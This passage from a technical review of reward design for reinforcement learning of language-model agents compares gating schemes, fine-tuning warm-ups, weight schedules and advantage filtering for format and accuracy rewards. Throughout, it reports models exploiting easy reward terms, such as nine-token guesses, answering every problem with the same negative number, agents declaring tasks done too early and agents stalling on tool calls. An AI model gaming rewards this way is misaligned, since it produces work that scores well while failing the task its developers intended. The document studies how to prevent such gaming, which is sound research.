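The difference in scale probably explains why the method succeeded here and failed in the other paper. In the training run that Ichihara and colleagues plot, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so normalising them reduced the influence of readability. Li and colleagues' rewards were all 0 or 1, so their scales already matched and normalisation had little to correct. Format and accuracy terms for interface agents are usually 0 or 1 as well, so MO-GRPO is unlikely to help these agents much unless the accuracy term uses small fractions, such as distance scores.

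### Whether accuracy recovers after saturation

In the brevity runs, accuracy stayed low even though the brevity term also saturated, with every reply under 200 tokens. Saturation should be harmless for a format term, because every reply then earns the same format points and they cancel.

Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight on the easy reward during training, raising it while fewer than half the replies earned that reward and lowering it afterwards. In the brevity runs, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of crossing the halfway mark, and the Qwen models trained on correctness alone from then on. Their replies were still only nine tokens long at the end of training, and their pass@4 scores of 0.140 and 0.222 were no better than with a fixed sum.

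This is probably because GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. A model that always answers in nine tokens never produces a worked solution, so the correctness reward can reinforce only guesses. Two Llama models avoided this outcome under the same scheme, keeping their accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone.

In the GUI-R1 sweep, scores were lower with heavier format weights even though the format reward converged early. The brevity runs show that a short early phase of training can determine the final result. They make it more plausible that early training caused the difference in GUI-R1, but do not prove it.

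A saturated format term leaves a model's replies much freer to vary than a saturated brevity term does. A reply with perfect tags and valid JSON can contain any action, so a model that has learned the format still samples different clicks, and the accuracy term can reward the correct ones. Format also overlaps more with accuracy than brevity does. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correctness alone, fewer than a quarter of its correct replies were short enough for the brevity reward, whereas every correct reply earns the format point under a strict parser that checks only whether an action can be read.

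Some rewards for interface agents limit what the agent tries, as rewards for brevity do. The agent in *GUI Exploration Lab* that declared its tasks complete too early also produced much shorter output, and an agent that stops at once never samples the clicks that would have finished the task. A format penalty on every turn can also shorten attempts by making long ones risky, as may have happened with the search agent in *MEM1*. The severe failures in mathematics and code are therefore more relevant to rewards that shorten an attempt than to a check for tags on a single click.

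## Redesigns that stop the easier term from paying on its own

In the mathematics and programming runs that collapsed, a model could earn points for a short, negative or fast answer even if the answer was wrong. Lowering the weight on those points often only delayed the collapse. A more direct remedy is gating, which counts one term toward the reward only when another is satisfied.

Few interface projects gate the format term. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions*, from September 2026, still trains the first stage of its agent with a plain sum of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy.

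### Conditioned rewards

In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues make the easier reward *r*ₖ conditional on the harder reward *r*ₗ:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the harder reward reaches *t*, a threshold the designer sets, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested this on competition mathematics with the 4,000-token limit, so a reply received the length point only if its answer was also right. Correctness now dipped only slightly early in training, then recovered. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

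| Length reward | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO, over limit (%) | GDPO accuracy (%) | GDPO, over limit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconditioned, weight 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Unconditioned, weight 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Conditioned, weight 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Conditioning gave the highest accuracy with GDPO, 3 points above the best reweighted run. With GRPO, it only matched the accuracy of the run with the lowest weight, and six times as many answers ran over the limit. Across all five tests, conditioning left GRPO's average accuracy at 68.3% and raised GDPO's from 68.9% to 70.3%.

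The extra long answers follow from the design, because a wrong answer no longer gains anything from being short. The model therefore has little pressure to be brief on problems it can't solve. Conditioning did make the effect of the weights more predictable. As the weight on the conditioned reward was lowered from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily, which had not happened with the unconditioned reward.

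### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues propose a similar reward, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One reward serves as the anchor, and the others count only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness *R*_P as the anchor and one easy reward *R*_A, the formula is

$$f_{\text{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ sets the size of the bonus. At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is short, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1.

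Apart from the constant factor 1 + λ, this reward is correctness plus λ times Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward. Constant factors cancel out in GRPO, so the two designs produce the same advantages when both rewards are 0 or 1. TAG adds a convergence proof and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

The proof uses the same three-action model as Theorem 1, in which GRPO always ended up with *a*₁, the action that favours the easy reward. Theorem 2 reverses this. If the compatibility η is below 1 and the primary success rate ρ is above 0, GRPO drives the probability of the primary-favouring action *a*₂ to 1, from any starting point and for any positive λ. A reply that earns only the easy reward now gets 0, the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. The difference in expected reward becomes

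$$\mathbb{E}_{a_2}[f_{\text{TAG}}] - \mathbb{E}_{a_1}[f_{\text{TAG}}] = \frac{(1-\eta)\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, *a*₂ leads by 0.405, whereas under the plain sum it trailed by 0.09. In the researchers' calculation, *a*₂ reached 99% after 395 updates, while the plain sum eventually selected *a*₁ from the same starting point. With η = 0.95, ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, convergence took 1.2 million updates.

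The training results were much better than with equal weights. The table gives the share of test problems solved within four attempts.

| Model and easy reward | Correctness only | Equal sum | TAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 1.7B, short answers | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3 4B, short answers | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3 4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
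| Qwen3 1.7B, fast programs | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3 4B, fast programs | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |

In the brevity runs, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than the 310 it used when trained on correctness alone. TAG was also less sensitive to its setting, λ, than a weighted sum was. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ went from 0.25 to 4.

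Even with gating, rewarding brevity can lower accuracy. Two Llama models trained with TAG and a brevity reward got 65.7% and 62.7% of their answers right, compared with 76.6% for both when trained on correctness alone.

Gating also did not prevent short wrong answers. In the smaller Qwen model, they made up 39% of replies with TAG and about 7% with correctness alone. These answers received no reward, so they probably spread by trait hitchhiking, meaning that the bonus for short correct answers made short answers more common in general.

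### Choosing the anchor by drift

To choose the anchor without assuming which reward matters most, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The anchor is the reward whose copy drifts least from the original model. They measure drift as the per-token reverse KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of each token's probability under the trained copy to its probability under the original, computed on replies written by the trained copy.

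The idea is that exploiting a reward often requires behaviour the original model almost never shows, such as answering every problem with the same negative number. The easy reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as the correctness reward in the mathematics runs and 12 to 21 times as much in programming, so the procedure selected correctness every time.

Measuring drift on text written by the original model would not have worked as well, because that text contains almost none of the new behaviour. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that measure gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have led to choosing brevity.

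With a format reward, even the recommended measure could lead to the wrong anchor. If training only raises the probability of a set of replies from *p* to 1, the drift per reply is −ln *p*. For a model that starts with 60% valid format and 5% correct actions, the drift would be 0.51 when training on format and 3.0 when training on accuracy. If the replies are similar in length, the procedure would choose format as the anchor.

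If format is the anchor and the parser is strict, the formula gives a reward of 1/(1 + λ) for a well-formed wrong action and 1 for a correct one. An ordinary weighted sum would give the same rewards, so the gate would have no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the easy behaviour to be the rarer one at the start. A developer who already knows that the action matters most can make accuracy the anchor.

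### Why requiring both rewards failed

A simpler gate gives credit only when both rewards are satisfied. Li and colleagues call it the AND rule and write it as min(*R*_P, *R*_A). Like TAG, it gives no credit for a short wrong answer. Yet both models trained with it on correctness and brevity ended up writing nine-token guesses, and they solved only 14.2% and 21.9% of the problems within four attempts.

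The AND rule also gives nothing for a correct answer that is too long, so solving a problem in 300 tokens earns no more than getting it wrong, while a lucky guess gets the full reward. At the end of training, 12.5% of the smaller model's replies and 20.5% of the larger one's were both short and right, so guessing was rewarded often enough to be reinforced. In the three-action model, both useful actions earn η on average under this rule, so the reward does not favour the more accurate one.

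When the bonus was for negative answers, the AND rule could reward answers only on the roughly 5% of problems whose solutions were negative. The smaller model stalled at 0.387, while the larger one fell to 0.051 and gave negative answers 76% of the time. TAG avoids these failures because it still gives a reward of 1/(1 + λ) for a correct answer that doesn't earn the bonus.

### What gating does to a format term

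For an interface agent, gating a format term is often the same as removing it. With a strict parser and a format check that tests only whether a reply parses, every accurate reply is well-formed. Writing *A* for the accuracy score and *F* for the format score, each 0 or 1, TAG gives

$$A\,\frac{1+\lambda F}{1+\lambda} = A$$

The two sides are equal because *F* = 1 whenever *A* = 1, and both sides are zero otherwise. The AND rule also reduces to *A*, so the choice between the two gates no longer matters. Theorem 2 does not apply either, because a reply can't earn accuracy without format, so ρ is 0.

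This removes any reward for a well-formed wrong click, but it also removes the only signal in groups with no correct reply. If a model writes valid replies 5% of the time and chooses the right action in a fifth of them, a group of eight contains a correct reply about 8% of the time and a well-formed one about 34% of the time. A format bonus would therefore provide a signal more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen model in the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues started with a valid-format rate near 5%.

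A gate changes the reward if the format check requires more than a readable action. The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time when it answers directly and 80% when it reasons first. If the parser can read both kinds of answer, the gated reward averages 0.9β for direct answers and 0.8(α + β) for reasoned ones, where α is the format weight and β the accuracy weight. Reasoning earns more reward if α is more than 0.125β, compared with 0.1β under the plain sum. Gating therefore does little to protect accuracy when the format itself makes the model less accurate. With ColorAgent's weights of 0.2 for format and 1 for accuracy, for example, reasoning would still earn more than answering directly, 0.96 compared with 0.90.

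Interface researchers have applied gates to other reward terms, where they are more useful. In *GUI-Rise* (2025), the agent summarises its progress at every step, and a reward measures how well that summary supports later actions. The agent gets no reward for the summary if its current action is wrong. An agent can write a good summary and still click the wrong button, so this gate removes reward that a plain sum would give.

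Within the accuracy term, *BTL-UI* (2025) rewards an action only if both its type and its arguments are exactly right, on the grounds that rewarding the type separately leads to reward hacking. In both projects, however, correct formatting still earns its own reward even when the action is wrong.

*SE-GA* (2026) uses the reverse gate, evaluating accuracy only when the format is valid. This is meant to make the agent learn the structure first. It stops malformed replies from receiving the accuracy reward through a lenient parser, but well-formed wrong replies still receive the format reward.

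### Teaching the format before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning on good examples can teach a model the format before reinforcement learning starts. Most replies then already parse, so a format bonus would add little and the reward can depend on accuracy alone.

WildAWM has the clearest test of such a warm-up, though its format penalty stayed in place. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the agent for three epochs on attempts by GLM-5.2. Skipping this step lowered the agent's scores far more than removing the format penalty did. Its score fell from 80.77 to 66.29 on live websites and from 21.73 to 13.54 on OSWorld 2.0. The agent trained without the warm-up still averaged 48.1, above the untrained model's 42.8, so the warm-up helped but wasn't essential.

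Most of that benefit may come from what a stronger model's examples teach besides format, such as how to plan, which tools to use and when to stop. In another test by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across three benchmarks and the project's own validation tasks from 22.3 to 31.9. To isolate the effect of format, they would need a warm-up with examples that teach the syntax but not how to do the tasks.

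Fine-tuning can also make an agent worse, as it sometimes did when Liu and colleagues trained MobileForge's base model directly on steps from its own attempts, without corrective hints. GRPO with hints gave the best results on the same generated tasks. A short fine-tuning warm-up followed by a check on held-out tasks would limit this risk.

### Penalising format failures

Under GRPO, a format penalty has much the same effect as a format bonus, so WildAWM's penalty does not solve the problem that gating addresses. However, its special rule for groups in which every attempt breaks the format does add a training signal that an ordinary bonus would not provide.

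The best evidence for rewarding format at each step comes from tool-using agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents on tasks of up to 20 turns in synthetic environments, with and without a step-level format reward. With the reward, format errors quickly fell to a low level and attempts took about 27% less time on average. Without it, the error ratio was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%.

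The *MEM1* search agent, by contrast, did worse with a penalty for format errors. A format signal may help when errors would otherwise continue for most of training, and may hurt when it makes an agent avoid useful extra steps. The two projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

### Reducing the format weight during training

A declining weight keeps the format signal while the model needs it and removes it later. *ToolRL* (2025), whose set-up the GDPO tool-calling experiments used, tried two schedules on the hypothesis that a model should learn the format first. One held the correctness reward at a third of its normal scale at first, then abruptly restored it. The other started both rewards at the same scale, then gradually lowered the format reward and raised the correctness reward to their normal scales.

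Neither schedule reduces the format weight to zero. Under GRPO with an all-or-nothing accuracy term, any positive format weight cancels out of the update in groups with no correct reply, so lowering it gradually changes the update only in groups that have a correct reply. Format stops determining the update in the other groups only when its weight reaches exactly zero.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a schedule that lowers the easier term's weight to zero, using agents that edit video. The easier term was a process reward for intermediate steps rather than for format. When its weight stayed fixed, the agent learned to keep calling tools to gather evidence and often delivered no result. The software cut off 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when the agent learned from outcomes alone.

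The researchers then reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it reached when trained on outcomes alone. On a fourth type, called Fine Cut, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone. The process reward helped early in training and was harmful only when it continued.

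Removing a useful term too soon can also reduce accuracy. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, with extra rewards for the quality of their reasoning. Reducing these rewards linearly did worst of the schedules it compared, lowering exact-match accuracy by an average of 2.35 points. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards faded too early.

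The share of valid replies is a better guide to when to lower the format weight than the number of training steps. Once nearly every reply is valid, a strict accuracy term is enough to maintain the format. Under a lenient parser, the format may deteriorate after the weight reaches zero, as it did when a small model learned mathematics from accuracy alone. Waiting for the easy term to saturate fully may be too late if it has already narrowed what the model tries, as brevity did in the Qwen runs of Li and colleagues.

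### Discarding misleading advantages

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged but filters the replies used in the update. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FDC-Ground*, a paper from the AAAI conference, developed such a filter for models that locate interface elements. Their reward combines a score for think and answer tags with a distance score:

$$R_{\text{dist}} = \left(1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)e^{-0.004d} + 0.5\,h$$

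Here *d* is the distance in pixels from the click to the centre of the target, *d*_max is the length of the screen's diagonal, and *h* is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

Near misses can score high enough to be reinforced. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, suppose one click hits the target 10 pixels from its centre, and three others miss by 60, 300 and 800 pixels. Their scores are about 1.46, 0.77, 0.26 and 0.03. If all four replies have valid tags, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.51, +0.25, −0.67 and −1.10, so the click that missed by 60 pixels becomes more likely.

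The filter, called FDC-Pruning, works in four steps:

1. The model generates replies until one is correct or it reaches a maximum number.
2. The program calculates each reply's advantage in the usual way.
3. If the group contains both correct and incorrect replies, the program keeps only correct replies with positive advantages and incorrect replies with negative ones.
4. It updates the model using the *m* remaining replies with the largest advantages, ignoring their sign.

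In the example, the program would discard the near miss, along with any well-formed wrong reply that format points had pushed above the group average. In the earlier group of eight with equal weights, it would discard all five well-formed wrong replies, because each had an advantage of +0.21. The correct reply and the two malformed ones would remain, so the update would still discourage broken format.

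In their smallest test, Zeng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web data with four replies per group and kept two. They reported 72.0% accuracy on web elements, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. Training was 1.18 times as fast (9,789 seconds instead of 11,541) because the program updated the model with fewer replies. With groups of up to 16, accuracy rose to 76.6%, but training took about 70% longer than the GRPO baseline. Groups of 64 took five times as long as the baseline and reached 74.8%.

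A comparison on all of ScreenSpot separates the parts of the method:

| Reward and training | ScreenSpot accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Hit or miss, GRPO | 74.4 |
| Distance score, GRPO | 85.9 |
| Distance score, largest advantages only | 86.7 |
| Distance score, FDC-Pruning | 88.1 |

The full method gained 2.2 points over GRPO with the same reward. The paper's text gives 2.6, but that compares it with a run that used a different distance reward. Checking the signs of the advantages accounts for 1.4 of the 2.2 points. In the study of seeds by Yuan and colleagues, changing the seed alone moved scores on a similar benchmark by up to 2.6 points, so the 2.2-point gain, which comes from single runs, could be chance.

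Replacing the hit-or-miss reward with the distance score added 11.5 points, far more than the filter did. So partial credit for wrong answers can be very useful when, unlike format points, it contains information about the target, even though it sometimes reinforces a miss.

The filter's main gap is that it does not check signs in groups with no correct reply. In a group with one well-formed wrong reply and seven malformed ones, the wrong reply has the largest advantage, +2.65, so the program would keep it. Generating more replies makes groups with no correct reply less common but does not eliminate them. Even with 32 attempts, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base models found a correct answer for only 73% and 78% of prompts. Zeng and colleagues also did not test whether the filter reduces harm from format points specifically.

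### What to log during training

A training team can't tell saturation from displacement by total reward alone, because it can rise in both cases. The team should log each term's average and how much it varies within groups. A format score near 1 that rarely varies has saturated. The team should also log the share of groups with no correct reply, because format has the most influence there.

The next quantities to track are the share of well-formed wrong replies with a positive advantage and the size of those advantages. In the group of eight, all five well-formed wrong replies have positive advantages when format and accuracy have equal weight, and together they receive 36% of the group's total positive advantage. Their share is 70% with weights of 0.8 for format and 0.2 for accuracy, and 100% in a group with no correct reply.

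Some of those advantages may come from the accuracy term, such as through partial credit for a near miss. To separate the two terms' effects, the team can recalculate the advantages from the same replies with the format weight set to zero, which doesn't require a second training run. In the group of eight, the well-formed wrong replies go from +0.21 to −0.38, so format points alone caused the reinforcement.

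None of these measurements can establish displacement, which requires comparing held-out task success between the main run and a run with a smaller or zero format weight, using several seeds for each.

| Measurement | Harmless saturation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Format score | Near 1, little variation | Often the same |
| Positive advantage for well-formed wrong replies | Fades as format is learned | May be high early, then fade |
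| Held-out success, compared with a lower format weight | No lower | Lower at the end of training |

If the main run is behind only temporarily, the format term has delayed learning without lowering the final result. The team should therefore test both runs at several points until held-out success levels off. Where possible, the tests should include live tasks as well as recorded steps. Scoring the same replies with both a strict and a lenient parser would also show whether a difference comes from the agent's choice of actions or only from its syntax.
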